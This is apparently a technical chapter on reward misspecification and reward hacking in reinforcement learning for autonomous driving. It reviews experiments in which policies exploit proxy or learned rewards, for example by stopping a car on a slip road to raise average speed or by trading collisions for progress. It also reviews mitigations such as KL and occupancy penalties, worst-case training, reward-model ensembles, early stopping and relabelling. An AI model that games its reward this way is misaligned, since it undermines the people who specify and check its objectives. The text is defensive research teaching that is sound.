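Nobody can plot the true reward outside an experiment, so in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote two reward formulas for each task. They treated one as the true reward and trained policies on the other. They tested nine proxy rewards across traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game.

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The policy controls the acceleration of some cars and observes the positions and speeds of those cars and their neighbours. A standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, but the proxy reward uses average speed instead. Pan and colleagues trained the policies with PPO, using networks of very different sizes.

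Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 m/s. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 22 m/s, and the average speed rises to about 21 m/s even though one car isn't moving. Over a kilometre, the average journey takes 50 seconds if the car merges and about 74 seconds if it waits ten minutes before driving on.

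Pan and colleagues distinguish three types of misspecification:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. One traffic proxy penalised lane changes too little.
- *Ontological misspecification*: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- *Scope misspecification*: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. One traffic proxy measured speed only near the merge.

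Training on the proxy lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies, including the three traffic proxies just described. A fourth traffic proxy was also wrong, because it penalised acceleration too little, but training on it did not noticeably lower the true reward.

In four of the five harmful cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. An engineer who extrapolated from small networks would have missed the change, so a team that moves a reward from a small trial policy to a larger one has to run the diagnostics again.

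Finer control had a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues rounded the policy's accelerations to smaller steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Driving policies may have the same problem, because their steering and acceleration usually aren't rounded.

They also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they examined. It was usually positive, even where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. It was higher for policies from early in training than for finished ones, so a high correlation early in training is weak evidence that it will be high at the end.

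These traffic experiments used formulas to compute both rewards from exact positions, so they show specification error without any estimation error. They don't show how often a camera-based reward model causes the same faults. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect faulty policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy.

### More progress and more collisions

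Jiang and colleagues used PPO with a critic to train a planner on their camera-based reward model. The planner outputs a continuous path, and its training loss includes terms that keep it close to imitation. The table shows NAVSIM scores out of 100 before and after this training, where higher is better.

| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 98.3 | 96.9 | −1.4 |
| Drivable area | 92.4 | 91.3 | −1.1 |
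| Driving direction | 99.3 | 99.1 | −0.2 |
| Traffic lights | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 | +12.3 |
| Time to collision | 97.1 | 96.2 | −0.9 |
| Lane keeping | 99.6 | 98.0 | −1.6 |
| History comfort | 97.6 | 97.3 | −0.3 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 | −3.6 |
| EPDMS | 74.4 | 74.9 | +0.5 |

Progress rose sharply, and almost everything else got slightly worse. A team that logged only EPDMS would have seen a small improvement.

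Extended comfort, the one sub-score that the reward left out, fell the most. *CodeWAM* (2026) describes it as a test of whether plans made from adjacent observations are consistent. After training, the planner's path therefore varied more from one moment to the next, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. History comfort, which measures the comfort of the planned path joined to the car's recorded past motion, was included in the reward and hardly changed.

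To see how the gain in progress almost vanished from the total, take the EPDMS formula with the weights that *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC is the score for driving direction, TLC for traffic lights, and LK for lane keeping. HC and EC are the two comfort scores. Based on the averages in the table, the higher progress alone would have added about 3.5 points, but the other changes took away about 3.1.

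This calculation is only a guide, since it gives totals of 81.4 and 81.7, not the reported 74.4 and 74.9. NAVSIM scores each scene and then averages the results, and *PlanWAM* (2026) points out that averaged sub-scores therefore need not reproduce the averaged total.

### What extra progress can buy

One possible reason collisions increased, even though the reward included a collision score, is that Jiang and colleagues' reward adds its sub-scores, whereas EPDMS multiplies by the safety terms. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that added terms allow compromises. In a sum, extra progress can therefore make up for leaving the road.

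Suppose a cautious policy makes 84 per cent of the possible progress and never leaves the road, while a bold policy makes 96 per cent but sometimes leaves it. Both get full marks for everything else. In the weighted sum, the bold policy gains 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 points for its extra progress and loses the weight of the drivable-area score each time it leaves the road.

Jiang and colleagues write that their weights follow EPDMS, but EPDMS uses the drivable area as a multiplier and so gives it no weight. If the drivable area has a weight of 5 in the sum, the bold policy scores higher as long as it leaves the road in fewer than 12 per cent of scenes. If the weight is 1, the limit is 60 per cent.

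EPDMS is much stricter. The cautious policy scores 0.95, while the bold one scores 0.9875 when it stays on the road and 0 when it doesn't. The bold policy has the higher average score only if it leaves the road in fewer than 3.8 per cent of scenes.

The sum is an inferred explanation that Jiang and colleagues didn't test. Although EPDMS is stricter, it still lets progress offset some failures. Collisions and departures from the road increased by less than 3.8 points combined, so a policy trained on the exact EPDMS formula might have made the same trade-off. The reward model may also have failed to detect some collisions.

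Two further training runs would help distinguish between these explanations. One would multiply the predicted safety scores instead of adding them. The other would still add the scores but use the simulator's sub-scores instead of the predicted ones. If collisions increased only when the policy was trained on predicted scores, estimation error would be the more likely cause.

The changes in the safety scores are also small. Jiang and colleagues evaluated the planner on 136 scenes, so a one-point difference may come from a few plans. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because progress rose and the collision and extended-comfort scores fell in all three of their runs, which used different weights on imitation.

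### Training on the exact rules

*DriveReward* trained a two-billion-parameter policy directly on PDMS, a rule-based score in which the collision and drivable-area scores are multipliers. Compared with the imitation-trained version on NAVSIM, the progress score rose from 74.9 to 80.3 and the drivable-area score from 89.7 to 91.3, but the collision score fell from 97.5 to 96.9 and the time-to-collision score from 93.0 to 91.5. A policy four times the size showed the same pattern.

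No reward model was involved and the safety terms were multiplied, yet progress still rose while the collision score fell. Jiang and colleagues' use of a sum may have worsened their result, but the result can be explained without it. When *DriveReward* used the reward model's predicted PDMS instead, the smaller policy had a lower progress score, at 76.6, and its collision score stayed at 97.5.

The team also trained a policy for Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that is closed-loop, meaning the car's actions determine what it meets next. They first trained the policy, an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model, by imitation and then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards. The combined reward adds the reward model's scores for legality and following commands to the rule-based PDMS.

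| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| Learned PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Combined | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

The run with the rule-based reward is a control, because its PDMS contains no estimation error. It raised the driving score by 14.8 points, while the run with the learned reward raised it by 11.2. The difference of 3.6 points is a rough estimate of how much the reward model's errors reduced the improvement, and it is surprisingly small for a model that had never trained on CARLA's rendered images. The table has no margins of error, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

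Comfort fell by 23.7 points with the learned reward and by 28.1 with the rule-based one. The rule-based reward has no estimation error, so estimation error can't be the main cause. A more accurate copy of PDMS would probably have made the ride less comfortable. The paper discusses the driving scores but doesn't comment on the loss of comfort.

PDMS contains a comfort term, but it didn't help. According to *PlanWAM*, the term checks whether acceleration, turning and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits, so a plan just inside the limits gets the same score as a very gentle one. In the NAVSIM experiments, this comfort score stayed at 99.8 or 100 after reinforcement learning. If almost every plan gets full marks, the term gives the policy no reason to drive more gently. The term's share of the points also fell from 2/12 in PDMS to 2/16 in the combined reward,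 which produced the lowest comfort of all.

A second explanation is that the better policies had to brake hard more often. The imitation-trained policy succeeded on only 14.5 per cent of routes. A car that reaches a crossing and stops for a pedestrian will have a rougher ride than one that hits a barrier before getting there. Comparing accelerations on stretches that all four policies completed would show how much of the discomfort was unnecessary.

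### Twelve rewards on the same roads

*DriveVLM-RL* compares its own reward with eleven others in CARLA. The team retrained all the policies with SAC or PPO in one town, with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. The policies choose continuous steering and throttle or brake. This is one of the few studies with a camera-based reward, an actor-critic learner and separate driving measures. However, the policy itself receives a map-like view from above instead of the camera image, and the simulator draws this view from exact data.

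*DriveVLM-RL* first uses CLIP, the network that matches images to text, to score that view from above against a sentence about a clear road and one about two cars that have collided. If an object detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal in the front camera image, a larger vision-language model describes the danger, and the score falls when CLIP matches the camera image to that description. The program converts the score into a target speed, which is low when the scene looks dangerous. It then calculates the reward by multiplying the score for matching that speed by scores for lane position, heading and stability. If the car collides, it receives a large penalty instead.

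The table shows seven of the twelve rewards on ten test routes in the training town, averaged over three training runs. Impact speed is in km/h.

| Reward | Metres per drive | Collisions per drive | Impact speed | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 (TIRL-SAC) | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Penalty for resembling a described danger (LORD) | 4.1 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Weighted sum of speed, lane position, smoothness and collisions (Chen-SAC) | 162 | 0.50 | 16.0 | 50% |
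| Penalties for abrupt control, plus a constant bonus (ChatScene-PPO) | 128 | 0.60 | 6.1 | 40% |
| Formula written by a language model (Revolve) | 134 | 0.60 | 10.3 | 40% |
| Fixed descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes (VLM-RL) | 138 | 0.10 | 10.1 | 40% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 187 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 57% |

The collision-only reward looks among the safest when collisions are counted per drive. But the car moved only a metre and a half, so the rate is roughly 47 collisions per kilometre. The best policy under this reward is to stand still, because that earns 0, the maximum. This fault was not visible in the average speed during training, which was 15 km/h, compared with under 0.5 km/h in the tests, possibly because SAC tries random actions while it learns. Engineers should therefore take their measurements from separate test drives.

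The weighted sum produced the opposite fault. Its policy was the fastest, and half of its drives ended in a collision at an average of 16 km/h. The paper argues that multiplying reward terms, unlike adding them, stops a policy from making up for unsafe driving with high scores elsewhere. The result fits this explanation, but the rewards differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

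VLM-RL's policy reached its destination in 40 per cent of drives and collided in 10 per cent. A drive also ends if the car goes more than three metres from the lane centre or spends over 90 seconds almost stationary. The other half of the drives presumably ended in one of these two ways, and the two faults would need different repairs.

On these averages, VLM-RL had about 0.7 collisions per kilometre and *DriveVLM-RL* about 1.1. *DriveVLM-RL* arrived more often and had slower impacts, but even this advantage is uncertain. Its impact speed had a standard deviation of 3.0 km/h across the three runs, larger than the average itself. In four unfamiliar towns, its impacts were again the slowest, but it arrived in only 5.8 per cent of drives, compared with 14.3 per cent for ChatScene-PPO.

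### Removing parts of the reward

Removing one part of a reward and retraining can show what that part contributed. *DriveVLM-RL* removed the collision penalty and let the car continue after hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Its policy averaged 476 such collisions over the whole of training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene-PPO. The descriptions of danger may have helped, but the count varied by 176 between runs, and at the end of training 27 per cent of drives still included at least one such collision. These results only weakly support the paper's claim that the policy learned to avoid collisions through semantic reasoning alone.

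Another experiment used only the image-based score, without the terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability. Collisions fell to 0.10 per drive, but arrivals fell to 40 per cent. The paper calls this "defensive stagnation" and explains that a car can score well by staying nearly still. That explanation doesn't fit the figures very well, because the car averaged 14.0 km/h, compared with 14.5 km/h under the full reward. The car might instead have drifted out of its lane, since the reward had no term for lane position. A count of how the drives ended would show which explanation is right.

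In a third experiment, the large vision-language model ran on every image instead of only when the detector found something. Arrivals fell from 57 to 30 per cent and collisions rose to 0.50 per drive. The team suggests that the model's descriptions included nonexistent dangers on empty roads, which would be estimation error, and that the extra work delayed the rewards. Training on stored drives with all rewards computed in advance would remove the delay, so if the driving were still poor, the descriptions would be the more likely cause. The image-only reward and the version that ran the large model on every image had only one training run each, so even large differences may be partly due to chance.

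### From symptom to test

A policy can have several faults at once, and one symptom can have more than one cause. The tests in the table are most informative when engineers change one thing at a time and keep the same test routes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises but the rule's score on the same drives falls | Estimation error in scenes that the new policy reaches | Label a sample of the new drives and measure the reward model's accuracy on them |
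| Both scores rise but an independent measure gets worse | Specification error in the rule | Train on the exact rule and see whether the fault remains |
| Progress and collisions rise together | The formula gives safety too little weight, or the reward model overlooks collisions | Calculate how many collisions the extra progress can pay for, then retrain with the simulator's collision score |
| Few collisions and almost no distance | Standing still has the highest return | Compare the learned returns of a parked car and a completed trip |
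| Few collisions, normal speed and few arrivals | The reward lacks a term for lane position or route | Count how each drive ended |
| Harsh braking, or plans that change from moment to moment | The comfort term is missing, or nearly every plan gets full marks | Plot acceleration and changes of plan, then retrain with a graded comfort term |
| Behaviour changes suddenly with a larger network or longer training | The policy has found a new way to raise the proxy reward | Watch drives from just before and just after the change |
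| The critic's estimate rises but the collected reward doesn't | The critic overestimates | Hold the policy fixed and compare estimates with discounted rewards on new drives |
| No score improves | The learner is failing, or the reward barely distinguishes between actions | Train the same policy on a simple reward, such as speed within the lane |

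## Limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward

When engineers find that a policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they can change how the policy trains without changing the model. The methods below penalise unfamiliar driving, lower uncertain scores, stop training early or restrict what the policy may do to earn reward. None of them separates mistaken high scores from deserved ones, so each prevents some good driving along with the bad driving it avoids.

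### Staying close to a reference policy

The usual penalty compares the trained policy π with the reference policy π_ref:

objective = learned return − β × average KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how differently the two policies act in the same state. It is the average of ln(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over the actions that the trained policy takes. Suppose both policies vary their steering with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The KL is 0.02 if the trained policy steers 0.2 degrees further left on average, and 2 if it steers 2 degrees further left.

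The weight β determines how much extra reward is needed to move the policy away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy squeezes past a cyclist once in every 1,000 encounters and otherwise waits, and the reward model wrongly scores squeezing past 0.2 higher than waiting. For a single decision with no later consequences, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of squeezing past by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. With β = 0.02, it rises to 96 per cent. The same β would limit a real improvement worth 0.2 by just as much.

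The penalty assumes that the reference policy drives acceptably. Engineers can also add an *imitation term*, which pulls the policy towards recorded human driving:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + w × imitation loss

Jiang and colleagues used both an imitation loss and a KL term. The imitation loss measures the distance between the planned path and the human one, and also trains the planner to pick the right candidate path. The printed formula, probably because of a misprint, subtracts the KL term from a loss that training minimises, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

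They trained the planner with three imitation weights w. The table shows NAVSIM scores, where higher is better.

| Imitation weight | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 98.3 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| 1.0 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| 0.5 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| 0.1 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 69.8 | 73.4 |

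Only the middle weight scored higher than the policy trained without reinforcement learning, by half a point. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so the ranking of the three weights could be due to chance. The paper reports that training collapsed at a weight of 0.1, but the EPDMS at that weight was 73.4, only one point below the starting policy's score.

Progress is slightly higher at an imitation weight of 1.0 than at 0.5, although a larger weight should move it closer to its original 83.9 if the imitation term is holding the policy back. All three policies gained progress but lost safety and comfort, so changing the weight tenfold hardly affected the fault it was meant to limit. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the weight of the KL term or train without it, so its effect is unknown.

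### Similar actions, different roads

A weakness of using a KL penalty on actions in driving is that one unusual decision can put the car in a different situation for the rest of the drive, even if every later action is ordinary.

Suppose that, with the reward model that scores driving close behind white lorries 0.5 too high, each drive begins with a choice between overtaking a white lorry and staying behind it until the end. The reference policy stays behind in 1 per cent of drives, and the trained policy in 60 per cent. Once behind the lorry, both policies follow it exactly the same way.

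The KL divergence is 2.1 at the first decision and zero afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the first step carries 1 per cent of the total discounted weight, so the average KL is 0.021. The extra time behind lorries raises the average learned reward by 0.5 × 0.59, or 0.295 per step. To cancel this gain, β would have to be about 14. With β that large, steering 0.2 degrees differently from the reference throughout the drive would incur a penalty of 0.28 per step, so the policy could hardly learn anything.

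Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising differences in the occupancy measure, which reflects the states a policy meets as well as its actions. They measure the difference with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = average of (trained policy's frequency / reference policy's frequency) − 1

The average is over the trained policy's own driving. In the lorry example, the policy spends 60 per cent of its driving in a situation that has become 60 times as common, so χ² is about 35. The penalty applies for as long as the car stays behind the lorry, not only when it pulls in.

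Nobody can count how often each possible camera image occurs, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the two policies' driving apart. They estimate the frequency ratio from its output and call the method ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization). Action penalties are more common, partly because they don't need a discriminator.

### Rewards that are right about ordinary driving

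The size of the penalty should depend on how accurate the reward model is. Laidlaw and colleagues call a learned or hand-written reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states the reference policy visits and the actions it takes there. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

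They then prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are per-step averages relative to the reference policy, and each σ is a standard deviation over the reference policy's driving. If a policy raises the learned reward by one standard deviation, the formula rules out reward hacking only when χ² is below 2.8 for r = 0.8, or below 10.3 for r = 0.95.

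The corresponding training objective is

learned reward per step − λ√χ², with λ = σ_learned √(1 − r²)

When the reward model's errors are unrelated to the true reward, λ is the standard deviation of those errors on the reference policy's driving. An error of 0.5 in 1 per cent of the driving has a standard deviation of 0.05. The penalty for spending 60 per cent of the time behind lorries is then 0.05 × √35, or 0.295, which exactly cancels the policy's gain.

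The guarantee does not hold if the trained policy reaches situations that the reference policy never reaches. It also requires r, which is the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, not with the labels. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a learned reward that generalises well to ordinary driving should correlate with the true one. Their argument covers estimation error, but a model that has accurately learned a bad labelling rule may correlate with the true reward much less than its test accuracy suggests.

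The penalties were tested in the motorway-merging task, where a policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the slip road. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.4 |
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 |
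| KL penalty on states and actions met | −1.25 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions met | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Each of these penalties prevents the disaster. The ordinary KL penalty on actions achieves 70 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, and the χ² penalty on states and actions achieves 84 per cent. Penalising only the states visited works less well (just −2.18 with χ²), perhaps because the true reward in this task also depends on acceleration, which is an action.

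The case against action penalties is stronger in two other tasks, insulin dosing and epidemic response, where penalties on states and actions meaningfully improved on the reference policy but action penalties did not. In the insulin task, slightly smaller doses added up to very different blood sugar levels.

These results show each penalty at its best weight. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that choosing this weight required the true reward. Engineers training a real car don't have the true reward.

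### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's driving, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Let P be the learned gain in standard deviations. The worst-case true gain, also in standard deviations, is

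r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts. The second is calculated as if the rest turns out as badly as possible. Their sum is positive for the same policies as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, so it doesn't prove any additional policies safe. However, it is the exact worst case and can rank policies differently.

In the merging task, ORPO achieved a higher true reward (−666) than the new method (−750) or the reference policy (−1,004). But the new method did better under the worst reward with a correlation of 0.3, scoring −268 standard deviations to ORPO's roughly −51,000. The reference policy's true reward differs from the one Laidlaw and colleagues report, so these results aren't comparable with theirs.

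That is a large advantage, but the reference policy scores 0 on this measure by construction. Every reward in the set has the same average on the reference policy's driving, so leaving the policy unchanged loses nothing. Liu and colleagues started training from that policy and ended with a score of −268. Either the training failed to maximise its objective, or the discriminator's estimates of it are poor. The formula gives no assurance about such a policy, even though its true reward happened to improve.

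Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator's loss in the original ORPO code stayed near 1.4 in the merging task, which is the loss a network would get by guessing. ORPO's success in that task may therefore have had little to do with an accurate measure of the states visited. Training the discriminator properly brought its loss below 0.2, but raised the training time from 5 hours to 10 in the merging task and from 7 hours to 37 in the insulin task. With the better discriminator, ORPO scored −799 in the merging task, worse than the original.

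The new method's performance depends heavily on r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the method earned a higher true reward than the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. They picked 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case score, which can be computed without the true reward.

They also suggest measuring r on a sample where the true reward is available. For driving, experts could score 100 moments from the reference policy's drives. If their scores correlate at 0.8 with the reward model's, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86, and a cautious engineer would use 0.72. The moments should come from different drives, because using neighbouring frames would make the calculated interval too narrow.

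### Subtracting disagreement between reward models

A single reward model gives no sign of when it is guessing. Engineers can train several, an *ensemble*, and lower the reward where their scores differ:

reward = mean score − k × standard deviation of the scores

This assumes that the models disagree where they are wrong. The table shows five models' scores for two pairs of plans, with k = 1.

| Plan | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward |
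|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind a cyclist | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.35, 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brake hard for a child | 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Slow gently and just miss the child | 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

In the cyclist example, the models' average score alone would favour squeezing past. One model gives that manoeuvre a low score because of the danger, and subtracting the standard deviation of the scores is enough to make waiting the better choice.

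In the example of the child, all five models learned from labels that punish hard braking, so they agree almost perfectly and the deduction is tiny. The deduction is also the same for both plans, so no value of k changes their order. The same thing happens when a single front camera can't show a car alongside, because all five models lack the same information. Pessimism over an ensemble can therefore correct some estimation errors but not specification errors.

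Deducting reward where the models disagree can also discourage good driving. Emergency manoeuvres are rare in the training footage, so the models may disagree about a good swerve. If the deduction makes rewards negative in unfamiliar places, a policy may also gain by ending the drive early, as it does under a constant negative error.

Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble in an experiment with a language model. They trained five reward models on the same preference data from the same pretrained network, changing only the random seed. They averaged the scores without subtracting any disagreement, so the experiment didn't test the pessimistic formula. A much larger reward model served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 15.97, the policy trained on the ensemble 16.12, their worst-case method 16.32 and ORPO 16.51. The ensemble's small gain fits the expectation that such similar models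 share many errors.

Running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one. Using different cameras, labellers or network designs for each model would probably make their mistakes less alike, but it would cost more.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Training on an imperfect reward often improves the policy at first and harms it later, so engineers can try to stop training before the harm begins. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from a geometric model in which each reward is a direction. In this model, the policy gains learned reward more slowly each time it reaches a boundary and has to turn.

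Suppose the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ away from the learned one. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the learned reward, it may be moving at φ + θ to the true reward. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward may be falling. This gives the rule to stop when

gain in learned return / distance moved < sin θ × greatest possible gain per unit of distance

With θ = 30 degrees, training stops once the policy gains learned reward at less than half the greatest possible rate, and with θ = 10 degrees, at less than 17 per cent of that rate.

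The rule requires an upper limit for θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the limit is too low, the policy may do as much harm as one trained without the rule. If it is too high, the rule remains safe but stops training sooner than necessary.

In their small simulated problems, which included grid worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the problem, because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall. The researchers knew the angle because they had created both rewards.

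The rule also requires knowing the distance between successive policies' occupancy measures. Karwowski and colleagues note that estimating these measures from sample drives can be resource-intensive and noisy, and camera images make it even harder.

A more practical version for driving is to save checkpoints and keep the one with the best independent safety record. In the earlier example with 9, 4, 5 and 11 collisions per 1,000 km, that is the second checkpoint. This version doesn't require the angle, but it does require enough driving to distinguish 4 collisions per 1,000 km from 5. The chosen checkpoint also needs to be tested on new routes, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

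### Reward caps and collision limits

A *reward cap* replaces every score above some level c with c, so the policy gains nothing by raising the score past c. To choose c, engineers need to know what score good driving should receive.

In the earlier example, the best speed on the road is 10 m/s, and a sloping error moves the peak of the learned reward to 12 m/s. Good driving deserves a score of 1, but the learned reward is above 1 between 10 and 14 m/s, so capping it at 1 gives all those speeds the same score. A policy that starts below 10 m/s speeds up to 10 m/s and stays there. A policy that starts at 18 m/s slows only to 14 m/s, where the true reward is 0.84. Without the cap, it would have slowed to 12 m/s, where the true reward is 0.96.

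The cap thus removes the correct part of the slope along with the error. It also doesn't change the reward for bad driving that scores below the cap. Reward models with outputs between 0 and 1 are already capped at 1, which leaves the half-metre pass with its wrong score of 0.8.

Collisions can instead be taken out of the reward and given a limit of their own:

maximise learned return, subject to collisions per km ≤ d

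A common way to train under such a constraint is to subtract a penalty for each collision and adjust its size during training. If the limit is 1 collision per 1,000 km, the program raises the penalty when the policy has 5 and lowers it when the policy stays below the limit. Engineers can therefore set the acceptable collision rate directly, whereas with a fixed penalty they have to work out afterwards what rate it leads to.

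Tang and colleagues set the reward to zero after a collision, which still lets a policy trade an occasional zero for faster driving. A limit on the collision rate applies no matter how much progress the policy could make by exceeding it.

Even so, the limit is less strict than the term "hard constraint" implies, because it applies to the average over many drives and the policy can exceed it while the penalty is still adjusting. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is below 1 per 1,000 km takes about 3,000 km of driving, even if no collisions occur.

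The collision count must also come from a source other than the reward model, such as a simulator's exact positions. If a network with *DriveReward*'s accuracy on collisions counted them, the policy could meet the limit by having collisions the network misses. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A car can meet any collision limit by never moving, and such a limit doesn't prevent blocked junctions or harsh braking.

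The evidence from driving is uneven. Jiang and colleagues tested a KL penalty and an imitation term on a camera-based planner with a learned reward, but did not test the effect of removing either one. The tests of ORPO and the worst-case method used continuous acceleration commands in simulated traffic, with exact positions and hand-written rewards. Karwowski and colleagues tested their stopping rule only on small abstract problems, and the ensemble result comes from a language task. The case made here for reward caps and collision limits rests on reasoning and worked examples, not driving experiments.

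## Correcting or replacing the reward model

Penalties, early stopping and collision limits do not correct the reward model's errors. To correct them, engineers have to relabel the driving that the model scores wrongly or use a different source of reward.

### The repair loop

A repair has six steps, and engineers usually have to go through them several times:

1. Find clips that the reward model scores wrongly.
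2. Have people, or a rule they trust, label those clips.
3. Refit the reward model to the old and new labels together.
4. Recompute the rewards in the store of past experience.
5. Retrain the policy.
6. Repeat the earlier tests of the reward model and the policy.

Recomputing rewards requires a replay buffer that holds the images and actions as well as the old rewards. A million steps at ten per second is about 28 hours of driving, and a reward model that scores 50 images per second needs about five and a half hours to rescore them. PPO doesn't need this step because it learns only from newly collected drives.

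After a team changes the reward model, the critic's value estimates still reflect the old reward, whichever algorithm the team uses. It makes sense to hold the actor fixed until those estimates match the discounted sum of the new rewards, because otherwise the actor keeps optimizing for the old reward.

Retraining from the faulty policy can also be slow. If that policy brakes late at every junction, GRPO may sample eight plans that all brake late, and comparing them gives little information about braking early. Restarting from the reference policy avoids this problem, but the new policy then has to relearn whatever the faulty one did well.

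### Which clips to label

Engineers can start with the current policy's own drives, which show the situations it actually reaches. These drives may contain few failures, and they don't show what the policy will try next. Clips on which the members of an ensemble disagree are more likely to change the model, but they miss any mistake that all the members share. High-scoring clips that people reject are the most direct evidence of errors the policy could exploit, and engineers can find them with the search for bad plans described earlier. Engineers can also stage failures in a simulator, including crashes that would be too dangerous to stage on real roads.

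Engineers can't estimate how often a reward model fails from clips chosen because it seemed likely to fail on them. If reviewers overturn the model's scores on 60 of 200 such clips, its error rate in ordinary driving might still be 2 per cent. Engineers therefore need a separate, random sample of ordinary driving to measure whether the model is improving.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) described a method called ReQueST. They trained a network on random driving to predict what happens after each action, then used it to generate imaginary drives. A user labeled every step of these drives as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of classifiers was trained to predict the labels. The reward was the average of three fixed values, one for each label, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

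Each round generated four drives. The first maximised disagreement within the ensemble. The second maximised the predicted reward, to expose bad driving that the model scored highly. The third minimised the predicted reward, which added unsafe steps to the training data. The fourth differed as much as possible from the drives already labelled, which helps early on, when disagreement is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

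One of the tests was Car Racing, a video game with continuous steering, accelerator and brake. The reward model saw small colour images of the car from above. Driving onto a new patch of road was labelled good, leaving the road unsafe, and returning to an old patch neutral. A program that knew the true reward simulated the user. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with labelling the drives of an agent that maximised the current reward model, which amounts to labelling the policy's own driving. ReQueST did better, mostly because the agent's own drives were too alike and rarely left the road.

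The more dramatic results come from a simpler task, in which a point moves across a square towards a goal and must avoid a trap. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe position and its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75 per cent of the time. But the test was designed to produce such a difference. Training started in the corner far from the trap and testing in the corner next to it, so a method that labelled only real movements got very few examples of the trap. This was also the only task in which the team measured whether their method removed wrongly high scores.

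How realistic the imaginary drives should be differed between the two tasks. In the square, the method had to be able to invent positions that the agent couldn't reach from its starting corner. In Car Racing, it worked best when every drive followed the learned dynamics, which suggests that staged failures for a road car should be ones that a car could get into. The agent planned its actions with the learned dynamics and had no actor or critic, so the experiments test only the repair of the reward, not the later steps of the loop.

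### Asking for a reason as well

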